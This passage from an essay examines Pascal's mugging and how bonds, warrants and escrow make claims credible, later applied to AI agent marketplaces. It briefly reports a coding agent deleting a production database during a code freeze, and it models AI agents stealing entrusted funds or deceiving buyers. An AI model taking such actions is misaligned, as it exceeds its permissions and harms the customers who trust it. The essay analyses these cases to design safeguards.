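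The guest essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses a series of trades to illustrate the problem. Each trade makes a promised happy life ten times as long and lowers the probability of getting it by 0.1%. After about 50,000 trades, someone who keeps accepting has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting the promised life, and will predictably die soon afterwards. They could have stopped at ten billion years with a better than 99% chance of success. A bounded agent avoids this, but only by eventually turning down a life ten times as long because its probability is 0.1% lower.

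Pascal could also treat very small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes someone who does this with any probability of 1/20 or less. A friend offers him a game with a 20-sided die, in which he wins a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and owes a "bazillion" dollars on a 20. He thinks he can't lose, because he treats the chance of rolling a 20 as zero.

A lower cutoff doesn't help, because any large risk can be divided into tiny ones. Hiller and Hasan's mugger says he might knock Pascal out 10 and one quadrillionth seconds from now, or 10 and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility has a negligible probability, but Pascal would still be wise to step back. A cutoff also makes decisions very sensitive to small differences in probability near the cutoff. According to a *Summary* of the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism*, an astronomical prize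 with a probability just below some level would have to be worse than a minuscule prize with a probability just above it.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses stochastic dominance instead of a fixed cutoff. This rule ranks one option above another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. If an agent is sufficiently uncertain about how much value the world contains regardless of what they choose, the rule agrees with expected value about many ordinary gambles. But it doesn't require the agent to accept offers whose appeal depends on sufficiently small chances of extreme payoffs. Pascal may therefore either refuse the mugger or pay him.

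The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would stop using the formula. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that when the theory leads to paradox or bad results, people can do without it, as they have for most of history. That seems fair for Pascal, who can fall back on common sense, but it doesn't help someone designing a machine that will follow whatever formula they give it.

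### Believing bigger promises less

Pascal could avoid the trap if he believed the mugger less as the promises grew. Bostrom's Pascal names his probability before he hears the promise, but Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries to refuse. He says that whatever probability he gives, the mugger can name a reward too extravagant to be that likely, just as the second player always wins a game of naming the higher number.

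The mugger accepts this and asks instead for a rule that gives a probability for each possible promise. For a promise of *x* days of bliss, Pascal offers

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)).

The promise is now worth less than a millionth of a day, however large *x* is. The mugger then produces his Boss, who says that if he promises *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same. If about a billion colleagues each promise 30 days, the offer is worth about 31 days by Pascal's own rule. Pascal puts the chance that these colleagues are serious at one in 1,000 quadrillion, but the offer would still be worth about 100 days if they each promised 90.

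Pascal escapes by adopting a new rule, under which the probability he gives the mugger's promise falls exponentially as the reward grows. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that he chose it only to keep his wallet. Going back to refusing to give a probability isn't much better, because he would have to explain which other questions about probability he may refuse to answer.

Hiller and Hasan prefer a reply given by a stranger in the alley. Pascal has been thinking about the wonderful things that might happen if he pays, but somebody might also reward him for refusing. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out.

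Yudkowsky had already rejected this sort of answer in *Pascal's Muggle*. He argues that the opposing possibilities would never balance exactly, and that with numbers this large a tiny imbalance would decide the choice. For a promise of 10¹⁸ days, a difference in probability of 10⁻¹⁸ changes the expected value by one day. But Pascal doesn't need an exact balance. If the mugger's refusal to post a stake makes a reward for paying less likely than an equal reward for refusing, a bigger promise only strengthens the case for refusing. However, Pascal has almost no evidence for comparing the two probabilities.

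In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson offered a less arbitrary reason for disbelieving large promises. Very few people can decide the fate of a huge number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should start out doubting it. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty and works out a version of it. Suppose at most ten people can be responsible for any one event, and at most ten such decisions can settle any one person's fate. Then an agent picked at random has at most a 100/*X* chance of holding the fate of *X* people, so the expected number of lives at stake is at most 100, however large *X* is.

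Under this rule, refusing a stake would permanently weaken the mugger's case, because he couldn't compensate by promising to save more lives. But the penalty alone doesn't make his offer a bad one. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives the offer a probability of exactly 1/*X*, where *X* is the number of lives promised, so that $5 saves one life on average. Dividing that probability by ten after a refusal would raise the price to only about $50 per life, which is still a bargain. Yudkowsky therefore adds the usual Occam penalty for complicated stories. If the mugger's story took 40 extra bits to specify, the $5 would save less than a trillionth of a life on average.

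The drawback is that the acceptor may become impossible to convince. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky, and the acceptor still won't believe the mugger can save a googolplex people, because no human could receive enough evidence to overcome odds of one in a googolplex. A physicist then brings the acceptor simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. They imply that humanity could have a googolplex descendants, so the acceptor has to reject the equations too.

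*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the penalty would also start us off absurdly pessimistic about whether humanity can do anything about global warming. This objection seems less serious, since ordinary evidence can overcome such odds. Yudkowsky calculates that overcoming even a starting probability of 10⁻⁶⁸ takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes deliver about a million bits a second.

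Yudkowsky also noticed that an acceptor who uses the penalty might pay after seeing the portal while still thinking the mugger is almost certainly lying. If the evidence were a billion times more likely if the story is true than if it is false, it would raise the expected benefit to at least a billion lives. The decision to pay would then depend on the strength of the evidence, regardless of the number the mugger named. He found this a bit suspicious. He thought the combined penalties were the best answer available, but called the problem "wide-open".

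### Paying one mugger and paying them all

A more practical reason to refuse is that paying one mugger encourages others. Someone with $50,000 who paid $5 to everyone who told this story could lose it all to 10,000 muggers. At Pascal's odds, the chance that any of them was genuine would be one in a trillion.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz develops this argument in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*. Muggers carry guns because people give money to people with guns. If people paid muggers with bananas in their hands, muggers would carry bananas. An acceptor should therefore choose a policy for everyone who might approach them, and the policy shouldn't reward people for saying larger numbers.

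Mowshowitz would pay once the sky opens, because the display must have cost the mugger more than $5 and so can't be a profitable way to cheat people. A stake could also make lying unprofitable, and an acceptor could then announce that they take staked offers without attracting frauds. The policy argument therefore supports refusing offers without a stake better than it supports refusing all offers.

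But the policy works only if other people know about it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) discusses the excuse "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else", which is convincing only if other people will find out both what the first person asked for and what they got. Nobody else is in the alley with Pascal, so he could pay this mugger quietly and refuse the next one.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post raises the harder objection that losing money to future muggers is an ordinary loss, and an agent with unbounded utility will think even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people outweighs it. Mowshowitz answers that similar agents in other worlds face the same choice, so a bad policy could do enormous harm there too. But he also says that, before meeting the mugger, he has to give genuine offers of this kind an extremely low probability, which brings back the question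 of what probabilities to start with. For people whose concerns have some limit, the policy argument is a good reason to refuse, even if they haven't solved the philosophical puzzle.

### Why it is a mistake to demand a stake behind a threat

Yudkowsky's original mugger made a threat. If Pascal ignores a promise, he is no worse off than if he had never met the mugger, but if he ignores a threat, the mugger may carry it out. Demanding a stake therefore helps with promises but can make things much worse when the mugger is making a threat.

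Schelling uses the sale of a house to show how a stake can make a claim believable. The house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If he just says he won't pay more, the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can see that he would walk away from a price above $16,000.

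A bond can make a threat believable in the same way. Suppose a vandal threatens to break a shopkeeper's window unless she gives him $50. He would pay $30 to avoid the risk of arrest that comes with breaking it, so if she refuses, he has no reason to carry out the threat. But if he has posted a $100 bond that he loses if she refuses and he leaves the window alone, he would rather break it. By demanding that bond as proof that he was serious, the shopkeeper would give him a reason to carry out his threat.

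When the claimant makes a promise, the stake gives them a reason to do what the acceptor wants. Schelling observes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Without that right, nobody would lend the corporation money or sign a contract with it.

Many threats also include a promise. A kidnapper who demands a ransom promises to release the hostage if the family pays. A bond that he loses if he breaks this promise would protect the family, but it would also make them more willing to pay, which would make kidnapping more profitable.

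The usual advice about threats is to decide in advance to ignore them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this solves Yudkowsky's version of the puzzle but not Bostrom's, where the mugger offers a reward. The first claim is probably too optimistic for an agent with unbounded utility, which would still worry about the tiny chance that the mugger would carry out his threat anyway. The advice works better against ordinary threats. Schelling adds that people have to show their obstinacy before the other side commits itself, because stubbornness does no good once the threatener can't back down. Being hard to reach can also help, since a racketeer can't sell protection to someone he never finds at home.

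If the vandal has already posted his bond, the shopkeeper may still be able to save her window. The person who would receive the $100 if the vandal backed down can expect to get nothing, because the vandal would rather break the window than forfeit the $100. The shopkeeper could offer that person a few dollars to release the vandal from the bond, and he would then have no reason to break the window.

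## Bonds that are forfeited if the claim is false

If Pascal's mugger left money at the inn, the innkeeper would have to know exactly what the mugger had promised, how long to wait, whose word to accept if the two men disagreed, and whom to pay. The terms of a bond have to settle these matters in advance.

### The life of a bond

Suppose an inventor sells a phone battery for $100 and says it lasts a year on one charge. The buyer asks for a $200 bond. They first have to turn the claim into a statement that an outsider could test, for example that a new phone of a named model, left on standby with this battery, will still be on after 365 days. Without these details, the inventor could blame any failure on the phone or the buyer's apps.

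A year may be too long to wait. A 30-day test that measures how much charge is left would tie up the money for about a twelfth as long. But the bond would then back only the 30-day result, and the inventor would lose nothing if the battery died in the second month. The buyer should therefore work out what the bonded statement is worth and ignore the more impressive claim in the advertisement.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a strict version of this step for AI agents. Each contract must include machine-checkable constraints, a pass-or-fail test, a reward and a penalty. The system excludes open-ended creative work and exploratory research because nobody can specify them this precisely.

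The inventor next hands the $200 to a custodian, such as a bank, a lawyer or a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). After the test, a challenge period begins. If nobody objects before it ends, the custodian returns the money and nobody has to pay an arbiter. Anyone who objects may have to post a bond too, which discourages frivolous challenges. The arbiter then rules on the evidence, and the custodian returns the stake to the inventor or pays it to whoever the terms name, perhaps the buyer or the challenger.

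Under these rules, the detection probability *q* depends on challengers as well as on the arbiter. If someone challenges half of all false claims and the arbiter gets 90% of those cases right, *q* is only 0.45. Leaving aside holding costs, the bond on a $100 battery then has to exceed $222, so $200 isn't enough. The same rules also lower the wrongful forfeiture rate *e* for honest claimants. If people challenge 5% of true claims and the arbiter wrongly upholds a tenth of those challenges, *e* is 0.5%.

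A short challenge period may end before anyone notices that the claim was false. A long one raises the holding cost for everybody.

### Bonding the actions of AI agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, work through these steps for AI agents that change other people's data. They give the example of a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In their system, Recourse, the claimant is the operator who runs the agent, and the acceptor is the customer who gives it permissions. A bond pays for some of the damage if the agent makes a mistake. The operator can post the bond itself or find a surety to do it.

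Before the agent acts, the operator has to register the type of action, the part of the customer's system it may touch, a recovery procedure, the losses covered, a payout formula, the bond, the evidence that will count and the deadlines. In the main database example, the bond is $10,000, and the payout is up to $1,000, depending on the number of rows lost and the length of the downtime.

Recourse doesn't cover actions whose damage nobody could credibly measure or limit beforehand. These include leaks of private data, irreversible transfers and harm to someone's reputation, regardless of the maximum payout the operator writes into the contract.

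If the agent deletes too much, the system first tries to restore the data from a backup. The customer then reports the remaining loss, and seven tests determine how the report is handled.

| Test | Question after a bad deletion | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Did the agent stay within the agreed part of the database? | Recourse doesn't cover the loss |
| Remaining loss | Is every remaining loss of a covered kind, and can someone measure or cap it? | Recourse doesn't cover the loss |
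| Exclusions | Is the damage free of leaks and other excluded harms? | Recourse doesn't cover the loss |
| Evidence | Do the records meet the agreed standard? | An arbiter decides |
| Recovery | Did the recovery procedure run by the deadline? | An arbiter decides |
| Computability | Does the formula give an amount from the records alone? | An arbiter decides |
| Collateral | Does the locked bond cover the payout? | An arbiter decides |

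A report that passes every test needs no arbiter unless someone disputes it. The scope test may surprise customers, because the bond wouldn't pay for harm an agent does outside the agreed area, which could be the most serious harm. Customers still need ordinary access controls to keep the agent inside that area.

Settlement doesn't require an arbiter if the database provider signed the record or anyone can check it against public data. A record signed only by the operator's own software goes to an arbiter. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tried Recourse in three small test environments, all the records were of this weaker kind, so the trials didn't show that operators could get independent evidence in practice.

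The main results come from simulated database work. Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (plus or minus 12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that checked permissions and tried to undo mistakes but had no bond. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470, where a unit is roughly one deleted row. The bond accounted for less than half of this reduction, compensating 1,198 units of harm. The other 1,332 units of harm never happened because Recourse blocked some actions that the other system allowed.

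An ordinary escrow account run by one company, with the same payout rules, also left 2,470 units uncompensated. The blockchain's advantage is protection against the company, which could otherwise keep the money, block a dispute or lose the records. At one set of illustrative network prices in the paper, settling an undisputed report on the blockchain costs $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 maximum payout. Parties who already trust a company may be better off using its escrow account.

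In the simulations, a bond worth half the maximum payout left 6,260 units uncompensated. Raising it to the full payout cut this to 4,760, and raising it further made no difference as long as failures came one at a time. But one software fault can affect many jobs at once. A bond ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of eight failures but ran short for bursts of sixteen.

### Who has a reason to challenge

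A customer can exaggerate a loss as easily as an inventor can exaggerate a battery. Recourse therefore requires a bond with each report of a loss that it might settle without an arbiter, and anyone who thinks the report is false can dispute it by posting another bond. Let *b* be the reporter's bond, γ the challenger's bond as a fraction of *b*, and *i* the cost of inspecting the evidence. A successful challenger gains *b* and an unsuccessful one loses γ*b*, and both have to pay *i*. Challenging breaks even when the probability that the report is false equals

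(γ + *i*/*b*) / (1 + γ).

If the reporter and the challenger each post $500 and inspection costs $50, the challenger needs to be at least 55% sure that the report is false to break even on average. If the challenger has to post only $125, 28% is enough. But a smaller bond also makes it cheaper to harass honest people with bad challenges. Kleros, the arbitration service that Recourse is designed to use, provides some protection by making the loser pay the arbitration fees.

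Changing γ doesn't help if inspection costs more than *b*. The break-even probability is then above 1, so even a challenger certain to win would lose money.

The formula describes someone who challenges every report they inspect, regardless of what they find. Someone who could tell from the evidence which reports were false would challenge only those, and would make money if more than *i*/*b* of reports were false, which is 10% in this example. If a bond deters so much fraud that only 5% of reports are false, outsiders can't make money by inspecting them. Once they stop, fraud becomes safer and may return.

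People whose own money is at risk have another reason to check claims. An operator wants to catch exaggerated losses because they are paid out of its bond, and the buyer of a useless battery wants compensation. But these people may not have the time or skill to investigate, and a false public claim may harm thousands of people so slightly that none of them finds it worth investigating.

When challengers were present in the simulations, they defeated every exaggerated report. When nobody challenged, losses rose about fivefold, from 3,782 units to 18,853. Recourse doesn't pay anyone to watch, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that small or unusual claims will stay exposed until there is a market for paid watchers.

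### Truth warrants

The economist Marshall Van Alstyne (2023) wants to use bonds against misinformation. In *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, he argues that fact-checking, warning labels and media literacy leave the checking to platforms and audiences, who usually know less about a claim than its author. He compares this to making the victims of pollution pay to clean it up. Governments usually tax or fine polluters, but the First Amendment makes it hard for the American government to fine people for false speech. Van Alstyne therefore looks for a system of rights that people can enforce without a central authority.

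*Truth warrants* (Nichols, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, explains how such bonds could work on social media. Someone who shares a claim can put money in escrow behind it, and anyone may challenge the claim. If it turns out to be false, the challenger receives the money, and if it is true, the person who shared it gets the money back. A jury of randomly chosen users could judge the claim, and the required stake could grow with the size of the audience. People could still share anything without staking money.

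Nichols tested the idea in three online experiments with 5,277 participants. In the first, 1,490 social media users each saw 20 headlines and decided which to share. Half the headlines were true and half were interesting. Everyone started with a 50-cent bonus, gained 5 cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost 5 cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true. This roughly copied the way social media rewards attention.

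One group could only choose whether to share headlines. A second group could also mark a headline as true at no cost. A third could back a headline with money, gaining 10 cents if it was true and losing 10 cents if it was false.

People who could stake money shared more true headlines than the first group (by 24 percentage points) and fewer false ones (by 8 points). The free endorsement raised sharing of true headlines by 10 points but had no detectable effect on sharing of false ones. So a reminder to think about accuracy explains some of the improvement, but the money had a further effect.

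Another experiment repeated the sharing task with new headlines and added a group that earned nothing for sharing.

| Payment and options | True headlines shared per false one, first experiment | True headlines shared per false one, later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for sharing | not tested | 1.31 |
| Payment for interesting headlines | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| The same payment, plus free endorsements | 1.00 | not tested |
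| The same payment, plus staked warrants | 1.64 | 1.48 |

Staked warrants more than offset the payments' bad effect on this ratio. But people who could stake money also shared more overall. They shared false headlines about 16 percentage points more often than people who earned nothing for sharing. A platform that pays for attention and adds warrants might therefore spread more falsehoods than one that stops paying.

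These experiments tested the incentive under ideal conditions. The computer already had the correct answer for each headline, so *q* was 1 and *e* was 0, and there were no challengers, juries or delays. Participants also earned 10 cents for each true headline they warranted, whereas Nichols's proposed warrants would only return an honest person's own money. That reward may explain much of the increase in true headlines, and fewer people might volunteer for a bond that pays them nothing.

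Nichols also studied whether readers believe warranted claims, in an experiment where 2,003 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines from 1 to 7. A label saying that someone had staked money on a headline raised the average rating of true headlines from 5.05 to 5.41. It also raised the average for false headlines by 0.29 points, to 2.41, and a free endorsement raised the false headlines' average by about the same amount. Stakes can therefore make false claims more believable. That does little damage if staked claims are nearly always true, but a fraud who expects never to lose the stake could use it as advertising.

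When warrants were available but the person sharing a headline hadn't used one, readers' accuracy ratings also didn't differ detectably from their ratings of a headline with no label. Grossman's buyers would have found the missing warrant suspicious, but these readers may have been too new to warrants to do so. An acceptor who wants to learn from a refusal should probably ask for the stake directly.

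*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports an experiment with 250 people in a simulated online marketplace where sellers could stake money on the truth of their advertisements. Warrants had nearly twice as much effect on sales as reputation signals. They also brought forward a product's first sale by nearly half the length of the experiment, which matters most to new sellers who have no ratings yet. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that warrants also reduced deception when AI agents did all the buying and selling.

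### Bonds on unwanted messages

In the mid-2000s, Van Alstyne had proposed a simpler bond with Thede Loder and Rick Wash, an "attention bond" to defend against spam. A stranger emailing someone has to put up a small sum, which the recipient sets. After reading the message, the recipient can keep the money or let it go back to the sender.

A one-cent bond would hardly matter to someone writing to a single person, but someone who sent a million unwanted messages could lose $10,000. The sender usually knows better than the recipient whether a message is junk, so the bond gives the sender a reason to screen messages before sending them.

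An attention bond needs no outside arbiter, because the recipient alone decides whether the message was worth reading. But recipients can keep the money even when they liked the message. That may be tolerable for a cent, especially if the recipient wants to hear from the sender again, but few honest people would risk $1,200 that way. The bond also charges senders for wasting someone's time, whether or not the message is true. It could make sending the same extravagant offer to everyone in Paris expensive, but a cent wouldn't deter a mugger who approached only Pascal.

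### Reputation as an unposted bond

A reputation can serve some of the purposes of a bond without anyone setting money aside. If a restaurant serves bad fish, its owner loses future customers, and the profit they would have brought in is the stake. This stake has no holding cost, and it doesn't need a custodian or a formal ruling as long as other customers hear what happened. But it only deters, since a customer who gets food poisoning receives nothing when the restaurant loses its reputation.

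The stake also shrinks when the owner plans to leave. Lei and colleagues cite research by Cabral and Hortaçsu on eBay, where negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

An identity that is cheap to replace has a similar effect. If a seller's good name should bring in $5,000 of future profit, but the seller can open a new account and win back the same trade for $300, cheating puts only $300 at risk.

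Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this problem for AI agents, which may operate under names that nobody can trace to a person or a company. In each period, an agent can do its work honestly or steal some of what customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. Cheating pays more than honesty in the current period if

[θ − *f* − κ(1 − *a*)]*v* > *R*.

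Here *v* is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in one period (unlike *V*, which is the size of a promise). The agent can steal a fraction θ of it, or earn a fee of *f* per dollar by being honest. It must stake κ per dollar of business, so the total stake *S* is κ*v*. Tying up a dollar of stake costs an honest agent *a*, much like the holding cost *h*. *R* is the cost of starting again.

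The condition compares two payoffs. A cheat takes θ*v*, loses the stake κ*v* and pays *R*. An honest agent earns *fv* and pays *a*κ*v* to hold the stake. The condition leaves out the cost of doing good work, which the model includes, so cheating can be more profitable than honest work even when the condition isn't quite met.

In the paper's main numerical example, an agent can steal 70% of the business or earn a 6% fee, and starting again costs 5% of the most business an agent can have. If that maximum is $10,000, the cost of starting again, *R*, is $500. The table adds a holding cost of three cents per dollar of stake.

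| Business entrusted in one period | Extra profit from cheating with no stake | Stake that removes the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$180 | none needed |
| $2,000 | $780 | about $804 |
| $10,000 | $5,900 | about $6,082 |

An agent with a better reputation can steal more, because customers trust it with more business. An agent with $500 of business has no immediate reason to cheat, but one with $10,000 needs a stake of about 61% of that amount. Holding this stake costs an honest agent about $182 of its $600 fee each period.

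These figures ignore the future, where reputation matters most. Suppose the agent values a dollar next period at 90 cents today and expects its business to stay at $10,000. With no stake, its honest fees from now on are worth $6,000 today, less than the $7,000 it could steal. If it values next period's dollar at 95 cents, the same fees are worth $12,000, and stealing looks like a mistake unless it can rebuild its reputation quickly. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputations change slowly, this comparison determines whether a better reputation makes cheating more or less tempting. If the agent can steal more at once than all its future fees are worth, every improvement in its reputation makes cheating more attractive.

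Customers can't easily tell how much an operator cares about the future. One that plans to shut down next month may have the same excellent ratings as one that plans to stay for years. In this case a posted stake protects customers better than ratings do, because the operator can lose it whatever its plans are.

In the model, cheating is generally less attractive if the agent must then start again under a new name, with almost no reputation, than if it can keep its old reputation, though damaged. A marketplace can therefore strengthen the deterrent by firmly linking proven misconduct to the account responsible, even if it can't identify the operator.

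In the model, larger stakes may lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because holding the stake makes future business less profitable and so gives them less reason to improve their reputations. Stakes might even encourage cheating if holding them cost more than the honest fee, though Gatta and colleagues leave that case for later work. They recommend the smallest stake that still prevents theft.

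## Escrow and payment on delivery

The simplest reply to an extravagant offer is to ask the claimant to deduct the price from the reward. When Bostrom's mugger offered to double the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet by the next day, Pascal could have kept the wallet and asked him to bring only the 10 livres of profit. A dishonest mugger would then get nothing, while an honest one would lose only the use of 10 livres for a day.

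If the promised reward isn't money, the acceptor can propose to pay after delivery. This protects them just as well as a stake covering the whole price would, and nobody has to hold or collect a stake. A fraud who can't deliver has no reason to make an offer on these terms.

The delivery must be final. In a common swindle, the claimant sends the victim a cheque for more than the agreed sum. The bank lets the victim spend the money within days, so the victim thinks the claimant has delivered first and sends back the difference, but the cheque bounces weeks later.

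### When the claimant wants the money first

Some honest claimants need money up front to cover the delivery cost *k*, such as a builder who has to buy timber before starting work. The two sides can split the job into stages, so that the acceptor never risks more than one payment. This works if each stage is worth something by itself, as a finished wall is, but not if all the value arrives at the end, as with a promised fortune.

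Advance-fee fraud relies on extravagant promises that the victim can't verify. A stranger writes that $10 million is stuck in a foreign bank and offers the victim $3 million for help in moving it. Once the victim agrees, the stranger asks for $2,000 for a lawyer, and then for money to pay a tax. If the victim asks the stranger to deduct the fee from the $3 million, the stranger replies that the bank won't release anything until someone pays the tax. In an older version, the Spanish prisoner letter, the victim's money was supposed to free a rich man from jail.

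Victims keep paying fees because each one looks small beside the prize. A victim who gives the story a 1% chance values the promise at $30,000, so a $2,000 fee seems cheap. When the stranger asks for another $2,000, the first payment can't be recovered, so the comparison is the same as before. If the victim's credence stayed at 1%, they could pay 20 such fees, or $40,000 in all, and each payment would satisfy the rule *pV* > *c*. They would do better to set a limit on the total before paying anything, and to lower their credence each time an unexpected fee appears.

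A claimant with a real right to $10 million could also borrow the fee by offering a lender 0.1% of the fortune, which would repay a $2,000 loan five times over. If nobody who knows the claimant will lend on those terms, a stranger should hesitate to do so.

The acceptor also can't wait for delivery before handing over something the claimant needs to do the work, even if it can't be taken back. A custodian can hold a password until the claimant delivers, but has to release it earlier if the work requires it. Changing the password afterwards stops further access but doesn't erase copies of the data. The acceptor can ask the claimant to work on invented or public data first, then grant access to as little real data as possible.

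### Escrow from one side

Paying after delivery exposes the claimant to an acceptor who takes the goods and doesn't pay. Escrow reduces this risk. The acceptor gives the price to a custodian before the work starts, and the custodian passes it on after delivery. (The custodian has to be independent, and some fraudsters run fake escrow sites.)

Escrow doesn't punish anyone for trying to cheat. A fraud who submits worthless work still gets paid if the arbiter misses it, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. At a price of $100 and a *q* of 0.8, that gives the fraud an average of $20, minus whatever the worthless work cost to produce. The acceptor still needs a stake to deter the fraud, but escrow returns the price when the arbiter catches a false claim, so Cochinescu's smaller figure applies. Ignoring holding costs, the stake must exceed

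(1 − *q*)*c*/*q*.

In the example, escrow lowers the necessary stake from $125 to $25. The saving equals the price, however good the arbiter is. With a *q* of 0.01, the stake would fall only from $10,000 to $9,900. Escrow therefore cuts the stake by a larger share when the arbiter catches more false claims.

### Deposits from both sides

Someone also has to decide when the custodian releases the money. Suppose a digital file costs the seller $40 to make, is worth $150 to the buyer, and is priced at $100. There is no arbiter, and once the seller delivers the file, the buyer has it whether or not she approves it. The table shows what each party gains or loses.

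| Arrangement | Buyer approves: buyer / seller | Buyer refuses: buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after delivery | $50 / $60 | $150 / −$40 |
| Escrow that refunds the buyer | $50 / $60 | $150 / −$40 |
| Escrow that stays locked until both agree | $50 / $60 | $50 / −$40 |
| Locked escrow plus a $100 deposit from each | $50 / $60 | −$50 / −$140 |

If the escrow refunds a buyer who refuses to approve payment, the seller is no better off than if he had trusted her to pay. If her $100 stays locked instead, she neither gains nor loses by refusing, so she can demand $50 back in return for her approval. The seller does better to agree than to lose the whole $100.

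With the deposits in the last row, the buyer would lose $100 by refusing good work, so her threat to refuse is less believable. But if she is stubborn enough to refuse anyway, the seller ends up $200 worse off than if she had approved, so he may still give her the discount.

The same deposits also give a dishonest seller power over the buyer. Suppose he sends an empty file that cost him nothing. If she approves it, she loses $100 and he gains $100. If she refuses, she loses $200 and he loses $100. Approving the file therefore saves her $100, and he profits on average if more than half of buyers approve.

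If only the seller's deposit were raised to $900, buyers would have to give in more than 90% of the time. But an honest seller would then have $1,000 locked up, including the price, and a stubborn buyer could demand much more from him. Two-sided deposits need no arbiter, but the outcome depends on which side is more willing to lose money out of stubbornness.

Software might settle this in the buyer's favour. If she could prove that her agent can't approve a file unless it passes a named test, a seller would have no reason to send an empty one. But she could just as easily use an agent that never approves a file without a discount. As with Schelling's house buyer, whoever commits first and can show it to the other side has the advantage.

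### ERC-8183

AI agents can already use escrow programs that put an evaluator in charge of the money. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common design for such programs on Ethereum and compatible networks. In this design, the buyer is the "client", the seller is the "provider", and the arbiter is the "evaluator".

The client creates a job with a description, an evaluator and an expiry time. After the client and provider set a price, the client pays it into the escrow program. The provider then submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of a file. The program pays the provider if the evaluator approves the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it. If the evaluator does neither before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund.

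Once the client has paid into escrow, only the evaluator can reject the job. This rule is meant to protect a provider who has started work, but the design lets the client be the evaluator. A client in that role who already has the file can say nothing, wait for the job to expire and collect a refund, which puts the provider in the second row of the table above.

An outside evaluator removes that problem, but the client and provider then depend on the evaluator being honest and attentive. Crapis and colleagues provide no way to appeal, and they suggest using reputation or staking for valuable jobs. Their sample code lets a platform pay evaluators a fee, but only when they approve the work. An evaluator who correctly rejects it earns nothing, which seems a poor incentive for the party protecting the client's money.

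The basic design doesn't require the provider to post a stake either. This can matter a lot in one optional extension, where a client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. The program sends the provider the money to be exchanged as soon as the client funds the job. If the provider disappears with it, the listed recovery steps return only the service fee. On a $1,000 exchange with a $5 fee, the escrow would protect only the $5, and the client would need separate insurance or a surety for the $1,000.

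### How well an evaluator protects the two sides

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes such a program as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once. In Xu's example, one agent hires another for a computation, the second submits a mathematical proof that it did the work, and the program checks the proof and pays. This description is fair when the program itself can check the work.

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the unchanged ERC-8183 escrow on an easily checked task, computing the digital fingerprints of documents, and compared three ways of approving the work.

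| Who can approve | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The evaluator, using a program that checks the fingerprint | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| Anyone, including the provider, using the same program | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The checking program stopped bad submissions from getting paid, but an evaluator could still leave good work unpaid by never running the program. Letting the provider run it solved that problem too. The researchers built the cases to expose these failures, so the fractions don't show how often evaluators misbehave in practice.

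Most work has no fingerprint to check, so an AI model may have to judge it. Sun and colleagues asked 14 models to rate the same 120 answers, which people had already scored for helpfulness. By the human scores, 48 were good enough to approve and 72 were not. The next table gives the results for three sizes of one model, Qwen3.5, and applies them to a job that pays $100 and costs $40 to deliver honestly, assuming that poor answers cost nothing to produce.

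| Evaluator | Poor answers approved | Good answers not approved | Average profit from good answers | Average profit from poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B (smallest) | 57 of 72 | 4 of 48 | $52 | $79 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 17 of 48 | $25 | $39 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (largest) | 19 of 72 | 19 of 48 | $20 | $26 |

Poor answers are more profitable with all three evaluators, even though the largest one approves only about a quarter of them. The stricter models also withhold payment from more providers who did good work.

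A stake would fix this in the last row. If a provider lost a $40 stake whenever the evaluator didn't approve, good answers would still earn about $5 on average, and poor ones would lose about $3. The margin is thin, and both amounts depend on this particular mix of answers. They are also based on human helpfulness scores, whereas a real contract would need its own definition of acceptable work.

Adding evaluators doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers required both Qwen3.5 9B and a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, to approve, the number of poor answers approved fell only from 19 to 17. Gemma gave no usable vote on the other two, so it didn't vote against any of the poor answers that Qwen approved.

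### x402

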